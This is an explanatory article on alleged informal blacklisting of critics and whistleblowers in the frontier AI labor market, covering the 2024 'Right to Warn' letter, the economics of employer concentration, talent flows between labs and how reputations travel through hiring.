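# Informal blacklisting and reputation networks in the frontier AI labor market

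## What it means to punish a critic through hiring

Informal blacklisting in the frontier AI labor market is the alleged practice in which companies that build the most advanced AI models quietly decline to hire researchers who have criticized one of them. A researcher who objects to something at one company, then leaves or loses the job, would be turned down by the others without explanation. The researcher may suspect the reason but have no way to check it.

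A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its researchers design the training of the largest models, test unreleased ones for dangerous abilities and look for ways to make models behave as intended. This work requires access to the models and a great deal of computing power, and few other employers have either. A university or a small nonprofit can offer a good job in AI research, but usually on smaller models or ones a company has already released. So a researcher whom every lab turned away would probably still find a job, but not one that involves this work.

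In this debate, a critic is a current or former employee who has objected to a lab's conduct, inside the company or in public. Any employer can look up public criticism, but employers outside the lab learn of internal criticism only if someone who knows about it tells them.

### The 2024 letter

Fear of retaliation gained wide public attention on June 4, 2024, when thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously: four of the five current employees and two of the eight former ones. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

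The signatories argued that labs know things about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share them. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law does not help much because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are unregulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may create a clear risk without breaking any law.

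The letter contains four requests to the companies:

- Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by holding back money an employee has already earned.
- Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Support a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
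- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In the one sentence that bears on careers, some signatories said they feared "various forms of retaliation, given the history of such cases across the industry". "Across the industry" describes where past cases happened and does not allege that companies acted together. The signatories cited no particular case, list or rejected application, and they did not use the word "blacklist". Each of their four requests covers only how a lab treats its own current and former staff, so one lab could honor all four while another refused to hire someone who had criticized the first.

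The threats that signatories described in detail at the time were mostly financial and legal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. TIME reported that he believed this would cost him millions of dollars in equity. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had signed, and told the magazine that the interview might cost him his shares. By then OpenAI had dropped the policy, after a report in Vox, and said it would not take back equity from employees who criticized it. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google DeepMind did not comment.

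In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton found the accusations thin and noted that the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more. This seems a fair defense of their silence about events inside the labs. It works less well for hiring, because a confidentiality agreement with a former employer would not ordinarily stop someone from describing a rejection by a different company.

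### Four things people call blacklisting

People who fear blacklisting often use the word for something they expect to happen. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until, by her account, the company fired her, recalled in the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022) that she knew she would "be blacklisted from a whole bunch of large tech companies". She didn't describe any company turning down an application from her, and added that she no longer wanted to work in that kind of environment anyway. Her forecast may well have been right, but it doesn't specify what she thought the companies would do, and there are at least four possibilities.

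Dana, an invented candidate, worked at Lab A. She told her managers that her team had skipped safety tests before a launch, repeated the complaint in a public post, and left. A year later, she applies for research jobs.

**Refusal to rehire.** Dana applies to return to Lab A. A recruiter finds her name on the company's own do-not-rehire list and rejects her, with no other employer involved. Meta has reportedly kept such lists.

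**A damaging reference.** Dana applies to Lab B, where the hiring manager phones an old friend at Lab A. The friend calls her difficult, or mentions the complaint. If Dana did not name the friend as a referee, the call is a backchannel reference. The U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ STAA Whistleblower Digest* (2007) summarizes a similar trucking case from 1994, in which an office manager told another trucking company that a former employee "took us to court". The judge who first heard the case found that the former employee had set up the inquiry himself to learn what his old employer would say about him.

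In separate avoidance, nobody contacts another lab about Dana. The managers at Labs B and C have both read her post, and each worries that she will one day write another about their lab. Each decides whether to hire her without knowing the other's decision.

In the oldest sense of blacklisting, executives at the three labs would have agreed not to hire people who go public, or their recruiters would consult a shared list of names. This is the most serious accusation. It requires the companies to communicate, so there would be a message, a document or a participant for somebody to find.

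In all four versions, Dana receives the same short email saying that the lab will not take her application further. She would get the same email if another applicant had simply been better. Labs do not have to explain their rejections, and some say in advance that they won't. Anthropic, for example, tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it cannot give feedback on resumes or interviews. This policy is common among large employers and is not a sign of bad faith, but it leaves Dana unable to tell why she was rejected.

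She would learn a little more from a run of rejections, because Lab A's private list cannot explain a refusal by Lab C. But she still could not tell whether the cause was bad references, labs independently avoiding her, an agreement between them, or a crowded field of applicants.

A critic is more likely to be shut out of the field if labs coordinate than if each decides independently. Suppose that five labs would all hire Dana if she had never complained, and that each has a 50 percent chance of refusing her because she did. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If they all follow one shared decision, it is 50 percent. These numbers are made up, and real labs would fall somewhere between the two cases, because their managers read the same posts and know the same people. If their opinions overlap enough, she could be shut out of most of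 the field even without an agreement among the labs.

Legal texts and official guidance describe blacklisting differently. Article 19 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, in *Chapter VI Protection Measures*, lists negative employment references and blacklisting as separate forms of retaliation, and ties blacklisting to a "sector or industry-wide informal or formal agreement". The description from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, is wider. OSHA's *Recommended Practices for Anti-Retaliation Programs*, advice to employers from 2017, includes both warning other employers against hiring an applicant and refusing to consider people who reported concerns in an earlier job. Separate decisions by Lab B and Lab C to avoid a critic fit the second part of that description, though they involve no agreement of the kind in the directive. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* gives a shorter definition,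 intentional interference with someone's ability to get future employment, which fits a hostile reference better than a simple refusal to hire. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill written for this industry, would forbid employers to "blacklist" but doesn't define the word.

The most useful definition of blacklisting for studying a whole labor market falls between the European definition and the wider American one. Several employers refuse to hire a person because of past conduct such as criticism, whether they act through a list, an agreement or word of mouth. Lab A's do-not-rehire list does not meet this definition by itself. A damaging reference can lead to blacklisting, and labs that separately avoid a person are blacklisting them once several act on what they have heard.

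### Refusals with a legitimate ground

A lab can also turn a critic away for reasons unrelated to the criticism, such as a weak interview or a lack of open positions. Cases are harder to judge when the criticism comes with a legitimate reason for rejection, the most important being a real breach of confidentiality. Labs hold valuable secrets, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, so they have good reason to hesitate over an applicant who has leaked before.

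The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted part of this. They wanted trade secrets protected and agreed that people raising concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But they also wanted protection for employees who publish such information as a last resort. A disclosure can therefore breach an employment contract and still be a justified warning by the letter's standard. Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to "keep their confidences", and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". TIME's reporters replied that his argument relies partly on the company's leaders behaving responsibly. Both points seem right to some degree. A hiring manager could sincerely share Achiam's worry and have no wish to punish anyone, but the effect on Dana would be the same.

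Outsiders often cannot tell the real reason for a dismissal. For example, OpenAI said it dismissed three safety employees for mishandling sensitive information, but all three dispute that account, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

One way to separate the two is to compare how the employer treats similar cases. OSHA advises employers who are about to discipline someone after a complaint to ask whether people who had raised no concern received equally severe discipline for the same conduct. The agency wrote this advice for discipline, but it carries over to hiring fairly well. If Lab B would also reject an equally good applicant who had once leaked a product's launch date to a technology blog, confidentiality is probably the true ground. If it would hire that applicant but reject Dana, her criticism looks like the reason.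 Only Lab B can make this comparison, because no one else has both files.

### What a hiring sanction needs in order to work

For refusals like these to hurt critics, or to frighten other employees into silence, four conditions have to hold.

The critic must have few good alternatives. A worker's outside option is the best job or other livelihood she could have after leaving her present one. The labs' refusal to hire Dana does her little harm if she can do comparable work for comparable pay at a startup. It does her a lot of harm if her outside option is much worse, and she knows this before she decides whether to complain. A poor outside option is more likely when employer concentration is high, meaning that a few employers account for most of the jobs in a field. Concentration can also give employers monopsony power, the ability to worsen pay or conditions without losing all their workers.

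Information about the critic has to reach the other employers. Dana's public post reaches them directly. If she had complained only to her managers, Lab B might hear about it through a backchannel reference, notice only that none of its employees who knew her would give her a referral, or learn nothing at all. Internal critics are therefore harder to blacklist, but they are also harder to defend because no journalist is following what happens to them.

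The other labs must also be willing to act on what they know. Each time Lab B rejects a skilled researcher for complaining about a competitor, it loses a good hire, and it may think the complaint was justified. An agreement among labs to reject critics would hold only if every member turned down every skilled critic who applied.

The last condition is a low risk of exposure. A lab caught refusing critics could face lawsuits and bad press, and could find it harder to recruit the safety researchers it wants. A single manager's private doubt is almost impossible to detect, but anyone who has seen a shared list could reveal it. A lab that wants to deter critics also can't keep the punishment entirely secret, because employees must suspect it even if they can't prove it. There is some sign that employees do expect punishment, at least for reporting concerns inside a company. One unnamed insider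 told the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, according to the group's *Call on AI Companies*. An employee who believes this may keep quiet even if no lab has ever rejected a critic, so evidence that researchers are afraid does not show that labs refuse to hire critics.

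## How many employers a frontier AI researcher can turn to

Labor economists have long studied workers with few good alternatives, mostly by measuring their pay. The same reasoning applies to a blacklisted researcher, though she may lose something other than pay.

### Why workers with few alternatives earn less

An employer has monopsony power when it can pay workers less than their output is worth and still keep most of them. It can do this because workers don't quit over a small difference in pay. They like their colleagues, don't want to move house, or know of only one or two similar jobs. An employer without this power would lose every worker if it offered a dollar less than its competitors. It would have to pay each worker what her output is worth, because otherwise a competitor would gain by offering her slightly more.

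Its size depends on how strongly workers respond to pay. Economists measure this with an elasticity, e, the percentage by which an employer's workforce grows if it raises pay by 1 percent. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each earn $100 a day, and e is 4. To attract one more worker, the company has to raise pay by a quarter of a percent, or 25 cents. It has to give the same raise to the 100 workers it already has, which costs another $25. The new worker therefore adds about $125 a day to the wage bill, and the company hires her only if her output is worth at least that much. It stops hiring when the last worker's output is worth $125. At that point everyone earns $100, or 80 percent of that value. In general:

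wage = value of the worker's output × e / (1 + e)

Workers get 50 percent of the value of their output when e = 1, 80 percent when e = 4, and 95 percent when e = 19.

The formula assumes that a raise for one worker means a raise for everyone in the same job. A lab can partly avoid this by negotiating separately with each researcher, but not every lab wants to. In the summer of 2025, Meta made personal offers to researchers at several competitors. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match them because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached.

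### Concentration and pay

The usual measure of employer concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every employer in a market. Suppose five labs have 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the job openings. The index is 35² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 2,450. A single employer with all the openings would give 10,000, and a hundred equally sized employers would give 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized employers that would produce the same concentration, which is about four in this example. Squaring gives large employers more weight, so the biggest lab contributes half of the index with only about a third of the openings.

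US antitrust agencies use the index to judge mergers. Their 2010 guidelines treated a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated, and in 2023 they lowered the threshold to 1,800. Both thresholds come from product markets. Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2022), in *Labor Market Concentration*, think a lower one might suit labor markets, because a shopper can buy any beer on the shelf, while a job seeker also needs the employer to choose her.

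The same economists used job advertisements posted on CareerBuilder between 2010 and 2013 to calculate the index for more than 8,000 US labor markets, each made up of one occupation in one commuting area. The average was 3,157, about what the index would be in a market with three employers of equal size. Within each market over time, a rise in concentration from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a fall of about 5 percent in advertised pay.

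That could happen without any monopsony power. If a town's call centers become less productive, some will stop hiring and the rest will pay less, so concentration rises and pay falls for the same reason. To address this, the economists predicted concentration in each market from the number of employers advertising for the same occupation in other places. The estimated fall in pay grew to 17 percent. This method can't rule out a nationwide decline in an occupation, which would affect every town, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

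Azar, Marinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration in US Labor Markets*, found that 60 percent of US labor markets were highly concentrated, scoring above 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, but that these markets held only 20 percent of employment. Most people work in big cities, where more employers compete for them.

An occupation can also be too narrow a definition of a market, since a bank teller can become a receptionist. *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, 2024) used 16 million resumes to see which occupations people move between, and combined this with data on over 100,000 local markets. It isolated changes in concentration that came from large companies' national hiring waves, which have little to do with conditions in any one town. Concentration lowered pay much more where workers were less able to change occupations. Moving from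 the median to the 95th percentile of concentration lowered pay by roughly 10 percent in occupations that people rarely leave, such as nursing, and by about 3 percent in occupations that people often leave, such as bank telling.

Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin's *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages* (2021) presents a model in which an employer's size directly affects bargaining. An unemployed worker applies to openings at random and bargains over pay when an employer picks her. How hard she can bargain depends on what she could find if the talks failed. Suppose one company has half of all the openings. If she rejects its offer and later applies there again, the company remembers her and chooses someone else whenever it has another applicant. It loses nothing by doing so, because all applicants are equally good in the model. The company's own vacancies therefore add little to her alternatives,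 and she has to accept less from it than from a small employer. In the published version, Jarosch and colleagues estimated from Austrian data that this kind of power lowers pay by about 2.6 percent, or 1,500 euros a year per worker.

This model is the closest of the three to blacklisting because it includes an employer that remembers a person and would turn her away, though it never has to, since workers foresee the refusal and accept lower pay. The refusal would also end as soon as another employer had a job for her. A blacklist would remove that way out, because several companies would act toward her like one very large company, much as if they had merged. In the 2021 version, Jarosch and colleagues simulated a merger of the two largest employers in every market. Pay fell by about 7 percent at the merging companies and by about 3 percent at the others, because their workers had lost an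 alternative too.

None of these percentages can be applied to frontier labs. The CareerBuilder data cover occupations like accounting, nursing and truck driving, where most people look for work near home. Frontier researchers are far scarcer, often move between countries, and negotiate over company stock as well as salary.

### Who hires frontier researchers

How concentrated the AI labor market looks depends on which jobs one counts. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted any position whose title or description contained an AI-related term, and followed moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of companies hiring these workers took in 55.8 percent of those who moved in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022, while the figure for other kinds of work stayed at about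 83 percent. The leading AI employers also changed more often. In the United States, about 73 percent of the most central companies kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91 percent outside AI.

On this broad definition, an AI specialist has many employers to choose from. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were all among the ten most central American employers in 2022. But none of them is a frontier lab, so they aren't options for a researcher who wants to train the most advanced models.

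The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra attribute the small number of frontier labs mainly to cost, according to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*. Training takes so much computing power that only very well-funded companies can build the most capable models. Newcomers also need huge amounts of data, and many websites now block the software that collects it. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, counted six frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere. It left out Meta because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately from the rest of the company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at the ten companies it tracked in August 2026. The count relies on public information and may be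 too low.

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by roughly 97 percent a year at OpenAI, 152 percent at Anthropic and 27 percent at DeepMind. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had 300 employees in total in 2023, and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* reports roughly 5,000 by June 2026. This growth gives applicants many more openings, but a lot of them are at the same few companies. Additional openings at one lab may be of little use to someone that lab has decided not to hire.

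Researchers also move between labs a great deal. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. As a rough measure of how concentrated the destinations were, the squares of these three shares add up to 1,262. The remaining 40 percent of leavers would add almost nothing if they scattered widely, and at most 536 if no other destination took more than OpenAI did. The index was therefore between about 1,260 and 1,800, equivalent to roughly six to eight equal employers. The 2010 guidelines called a market moderately concentrated between 1,500 and 2,500, so the destinations fell in the lower part of that band or below it. The calculation includes people who left frontier work altogether. A DeepMind researcher whom Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all refused would be shut out of the companies that 60 percent of those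 who left had joined.

Movement between labs is also lopsided. *Fortune* (2025) reported an earlier SignalFire analysis in which engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These ratios suggest that one lab's opinion of a candidate can matter much more than another's, but they don't show that Anthropic's staff lack alternatives, because they reflect where people wanted to work as well as which labs would hire them. *Fortune* also mentioned strict noncompetes, contract terms that bar someone from joining a competitor for a period after leaving. Where a court would enforce one, it rules out every competing lab for that period.

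New research companies give researchers more employers to choose from. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, and three colleagues left to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, had already founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Recruiters call such companies neolabs. Radical Ventures, an investor in AI companies, describes them as closer to private research institutes than to ordinary startups, and argues that they attract researchers who dislike the commercial pressure at the big labs. It acknowledges that the big labs still have unmatched computing power.

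It is unclear how many of the newcomers will last. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and the following January several of its researchers left for OpenAI. *Fortune* (2026) took this as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones. After reports that Thinking Machines had fired one of the researchers for unethical conduct, OpenAI responded, "We do not share these concerns." A former employer's bad opinion evidently does not always keep a researcher from being hired. But this researcher was not known as a critic of the labs, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat one. *Fortune* also noted that several young Chinese companies build competitive models but draw on a different pool of researchers, so they add few practical options for most people at the American and British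 labs.

A university is the traditional alternative. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarized research that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States through census records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. By 2019, the top 1 percent earned $1.94 million a year or more in industry, compared with $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Researchers who left academia for good wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year afterward. Universities hire largely on publications, so a long career in a company probably makes it harder to go back. Nolan noted that DeepMind has also tightened its publishing rules, including by placing a six-month embargo on some papers.

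### High pay as evidence against monopsony power

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, put the pay packages of standout AI researchers at $5 million a year or more. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), a Chinese roundup of foreign press coverage, reported that OpenAI employees received an average of about $1.5 million in stock and that the very top researchers were offered up to $300 million over four years. It also warned that some of the circulating figures were inflated, and noted that Meta's technology chief had denied reports of $100 million signing bonuses.

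The Brookings commentary argues that researchers hold power over the labs. One technologist told its author that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. A lab can't easily replace such people, so it has to listen to them. Employees have pushed back against military contracts, and at OpenAI they threatened to leave en masse until the board brought back the chief executive it had fired. On this view, a lab would be foolish to turn away a skilled researcher for having once complained about a competitor.

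This is a good argument as far as model builders' pay is concerned. Employers with a lot of power over a labor market don't need to phone each other's staff with personal offers. These offers are better evidence than the size of the salaries, because the formula depends on the share of her work's value that a worker receives. If a researcher earns $5 million for work worth $6 million, e = 5, which is ordinary. If her work is worth $20 million, e = 1/3, which means her employer has enormous power over her pay. Nobody outside a lab can measure the value of a researcher's work, and the labs themselves probably have only a rough idea.

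Loyalty can also give an employer power over its workers. Amodei said that Anthropic's employees were staying despite Meta's offers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports SignalFire data consistent with his claim: 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If many workers would stay even for much less money, e is low, and the employer could underpay them. But this power comes from people liking their job or believing in the company's mission. A critic who has stopped believing in the mission is freer to leave than her colleagues, but she may not find comparable work any more easily.

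The bidding is also selective. Amodei complained that Meta had approached some engineers and ignored others who were just as good. Bidding raises pay only for people whom at least two employers want. The average salary can be high even if nobody will hire a handful of people, and critics are few enough that their exclusion would not show up in the average.

A researcher can therefore be rich and still have very few places to do the work she cares about. This argument is fairly weak for the most famous researchers. If every lab had refused to hire Silver, investors would presumably still have given him a billion dollars, and he could have built his own lab. The argument is stronger for work that depends on one company's models. Suppose Dana, the invented safety researcher who complained about Lab A, wants to check Lab A's next model for dangerous abilities before its release. Only Lab A can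 offer her that work, unless it gives outsiders access.

Of the two occupations in the study of bank tellers and nurses, a frontier researcher is probably more like the teller in terms of income, because banks, large technology companies and startups all want her skills, but she may be more like the nurse in terms of the work itself. Economists measure the effects of employer concentration by looking at wages, so their estimates would miss most of the harm to someone who takes a well-paid job at a bank after failing to get back into safety research.

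### Safety, policy and junior staff

People who train models have the most alternatives. Every lab needs them, most of the new research companies exist to train models, and much of the publicity about pay concerns them. Safety researchers' options vary more, because some can work well with released models while others need a lab's unreleased ones. Organizations that test models independently also hire safety researchers, but often rely on the labs for access. A new company racing to train its first model may not have a safety team, so where a model builder has ten potential employers, a safety researcher could have four or five. This is hard to check because Zeki's job categories do not distinguish between the two groups.

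The Brookings argument about scarcity applies poorly to policy staff, who write a lab's rules for releasing models or deal with governments. Many more people can do this work than can do frontier research, so a lab loses less by rejecting any one of them. But their skills are easier to use in government departments, think tanks and law firms than knowledge of how to train a giant model. A policy researcher whom the labs refused to hire would probably keep a career in the field, but might lose the chance to influence decisions from inside a lab.

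Junior researchers have the least protection. SignalFire found in 2026 that hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff was about 65 percent below its 2019 level at twelve large technology companies and about 76 percent below it at early-stage startups. These figures don't cover the frontier labs as a group, but they do cover many of the places where a young researcher would otherwise look for work. Junior researchers also have few published results and few former colleagues who can vouch for them.

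### What refusals cost when there are few employers

A researcher's chance of getting an offer depends heavily on how many labs will consider her. Suppose Dana applies to five labs, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of making her an offer. The chance that all five turn her down is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so she has an 83 percent chance of at least one offer. If one lab refuses to consider her because of her complaint, her chance falls only to 76 percent. If four refuse, it falls to 30 percent.

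A comparison of twenty employers with five is fairer if the expected number of offers stays at 1.5, which means each of the twenty has a 7.5 percent chance of hiring her. If each had the same 30 percent chance as the five, four refusals would make almost no difference, but the twenty would then be offering four times as many jobs.

| Dana's chance of at least one offer | Five employers, 30% each | Twenty employers, 30% each | Twenty employers, 7.5% each |
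|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses | 83% | 99.9% | 79% |
| One refuses | 76% | 99.9% | 77% |
| Four refuse | 30% | 99.7% | 71% |

The right-hand column shows a field with the same demand for Dana's work, spread over more employers. Four hostile managers lower her chances by 8 percentage points there, compared with 53 in the field of five. About sixteen employers would have to refuse her to do comparable damage in the larger field, which would be much harder to arrange and to hide.

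Refusals also weaken her bargaining position if she gets an offer. With five labs open to her, she has a 47 percent chance of receiving at least two offers, which she can use to negotiate better terms. If one lab refuses to consider her, the chance falls to 35 percent. If four refuse, it is zero, and the remaining lab can offer her less. A blacklist could therefore lower her pay even if she finds a job at a frontier lab.

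The effect depends on how much the labs want the researcher. A star with a 90 percent chance at each of five labs still has a 90 percent chance of an offer after four refuse her, though she loses some leverage. A junior applicant with a 5 percent chance at each lab starts with a 23 percent chance of at least one offer, and the same four refusals reduce it to 5 percent.

All of these figures depend on the labs deciding independently, so that a rejection by Lab B does not change the odds at Lab C. That is unrealistic even without any criticism, because labs look for similar skills. Suppose instead that half of all applicants are strong and have a 50 percent chance at each lab, while the other half are weak and have a 10 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent, but the overall chance of at least one offer from five labs falls from 83 percent to 69. When four labs refuse, a strong applicant's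 chance falls from 97 percent to 50, and a weak applicant's falls from 41 percent to 10. If the labs agreed perfectly about every applicant, applying to five would give the same chance of an offer as applying to one, so refusals by four of them would not reduce an applicant's chance.

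## How a critic's reputation reaches other employers

Lab B can read Dana's public post, but it has to ask people who were at Lab A what her managers there thought of her, or guess from the way she left.

### From first contact to offer

A lab may form an opinion of Dana before she applies. In OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), a recorded talk, Sarah Warkov described her job as a sourcer, someone who looks for promising candidates and persuades them to interview. Sourcers at OpenAI keep track of "who's joining where", handle the early calls and advise hiring teams on how to proceed. A sourcer who had heard that Dana was difficult could decide never to write to her, and she would not get even a rejection email. Warkov said that sourcers base their advice to hiring teams on skills and experience, and a colleague, Red Avila, said that hiring was not about "having a perfect reputation".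 These remarks are mildly encouraging for critics, but Avila was making a general point about adaptable people to potential applicants, not stating a policy on people who have criticized an employer.

If Dana applies unprompted, she will be one of more than 1,000 applicants Warkov reviews each month while supporting OpenAI's robotics group. Spending two hours on reviews every working day would allow about two and a half minutes for each applicant. A referral from someone at OpenAI could get Dana a longer look.

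Some applicants get noticed outside the usual application process. Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, written by a research lead at the nonprofit institute Ai2, describes two recent hires whom the writer first noticed through a blog and a cold email. The piece also advises job seekers to avoid negative signals because competition is so strong. Its examples are small, such as a junior researcher appearing as a middle author on too many papers, or a single blog post that reads like careless AI output. If an employer holds things like these against an applicant, a public fight with her last company could easily count against her too. Ai2 is not a frontier lab, though, and its hiring may be more personal than at a company with thousands of employees.

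Interconnects also points out that the public almost never sees the work that people leaving closed labs did there. If Dana's best research is confidential, Lab B has less of it to read and has to rely more on the word of people who saw it.

According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, candidates have an introductory call, take one or more skills tests, and then have four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. The recruiter "may ask for references" only at the decision stage. This order is fairly good for a critic, because she can show her ability before the recruiter asks for references. A bad reference can still lose her the offer, but it has to outweigh several hours of good interviews.

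Anthropic has sometimes asked for references earlier. In a posting for its Fellows program, which pays people to do research for about four months, Anthropic placed the reference check alongside the initial application, before the technical assessments. For economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, it tells applicants only that it may ask for references later in the process. *What Is the Anthropic Interview Process Like?*, a guide from the interview-coaching site Design Gurus, describes references as part of a final stage in which candidates talk to a specific team. Anthropic's main careers page doesn't mention references.

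Dana picks people who like her as named references, but she can't choose whom an employer contacts for a backchannel reference. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's careers page mentions backchannel references, and there is no documentation of how often hiring managers at either lab ask for them. Some probably do, since a message to an old colleague takes a minute and doesn't have to be recorded.

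The last obstacle is team matching, which OpenAI usually leaves until the end of the hiring process, according to Exponent, another coaching site. Dana could pass every test and then find that no team wants her. Interconnects recommends that employers first ask whether a person is good, and then whether they will thrive in that organization. The second question is sensible, especially for a small team, but vague enough to cover almost any reservation. A manager who has heard that Dana is hard to work with can answer no without thinking about her complaint.

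Even candidates who reach the reference stage may learn little about why they were rejected. One anonymous reviewer on the employer-review site Glassdoor described completing six interviews and reference checks at Anthropic, then hearing nothing for 12 days. Eventually the company replied that it had chosen someone else. A bad reference could explain this, but so could a stronger candidate or a disorganized recruiter, and the reviewer did not mention having criticized anyone. Anthropic asks rejected applicants to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their experience or skills change materially, so a mistaken reference could delay someone's next application by a year.

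### A small circle

How easily Lab B can find someone who knows Dana depends on how closely connected the field is. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) call the AI industry "relatively tight-knit" and suggest that this may make the social consequences of whistleblowing worse. They rely on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that San Francisco "already feels like a peculiar AI-researcher-college-town". Aschenbrenner described a "weirdly-small circle" of people who work on the same problems during the day and spend their weekends together, and often referred to the city's gossip and rumor mill.

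This is one insider's impression of one city, but staff moves between labs support it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" that hires from the same small pool. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. People who move bring their opinions of former colleagues with them. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, so a manager there who is considering an applicant from Apple may only need to ask coworkers about them.

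These connections can build up quickly. Suppose Dana worked closely with 40 people at Lab A, and each had a 5 percent chance of moving to Lab B in the year after she left. The chance that none of them did is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, so there is about an 87 percent chance that Lab B employs at least one person who knows her well. If she had worked closely with only 10 people, the chance would be about 40 percent. The 5 percent is invented, and in reality people often move in groups, which makes it more likely that several of her colleagues end up at Lab B or that none do.

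The circle doesn't necessarily punish anyone, since its connections can spread corrections as well as rumors. If one of those colleagues thinks Dana was right about the safety tests, Lab B may hear a better account of her than her résumé gives. A closely connected field makes it easier for employers to act on a person's reputation, but whether critics do worse as a result depends on what people say about them and how much employers care.

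### How much a personal word changes hiring

Economists have studied referrals more than backchannel calls, partly because companies record referrals. At nine large firms in call centers, trucking and high technology, referred applicants were more likely to get an offer than others, even though the two groups had similar skills. Once hired, they were much less likely to quit than non-referred hires. They were about as productive by most measures, but had fewer accidents in trucking and more patents in high technology. Employers therefore seem to have decent reasons for listening to their staff about applicants.

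The high-technology firms are the employers in this research most like a frontier lab. But the research compares applicants who had a referral with applicants who did not, so it can't show how much an employee hurts someone's chances by advising against them. It is more relevant to the less visible disadvantage of having no referral. A former colleague who refers Dana associates themselves with her. If her complaint made her controversial, even people who admire her may prefer not to refer her, and she then competes against applicants who have a referral.

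Employee referrals could have a similar effect. In *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, Hoffman (2017) lists as a possible benefit that referrals can bring in people who share existing employees' values, but also lists nepotism and "undesirable commonalities" as drawbacks. If Lab B's researchers mostly recommend friends who share their views about how cautious a lab should be, someone with Dana's views may rarely be recommended, even though nobody decided to exclude her.

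The evidence about cause and effect is better for written references. In *The Value of Reference Letters*, Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020) worked with real job seekers in South Africa, whose former employers rated their skills on a simple reference letter form. The researchers then sent 2,050 applications for entry-level jobs such as cleaning, retail and call-center work, attaching each person's letter to only some of them. A letter raised the share of applications that drew a response from 4.2 percent to 6.7 percent. Almost all of the benefit went to women.

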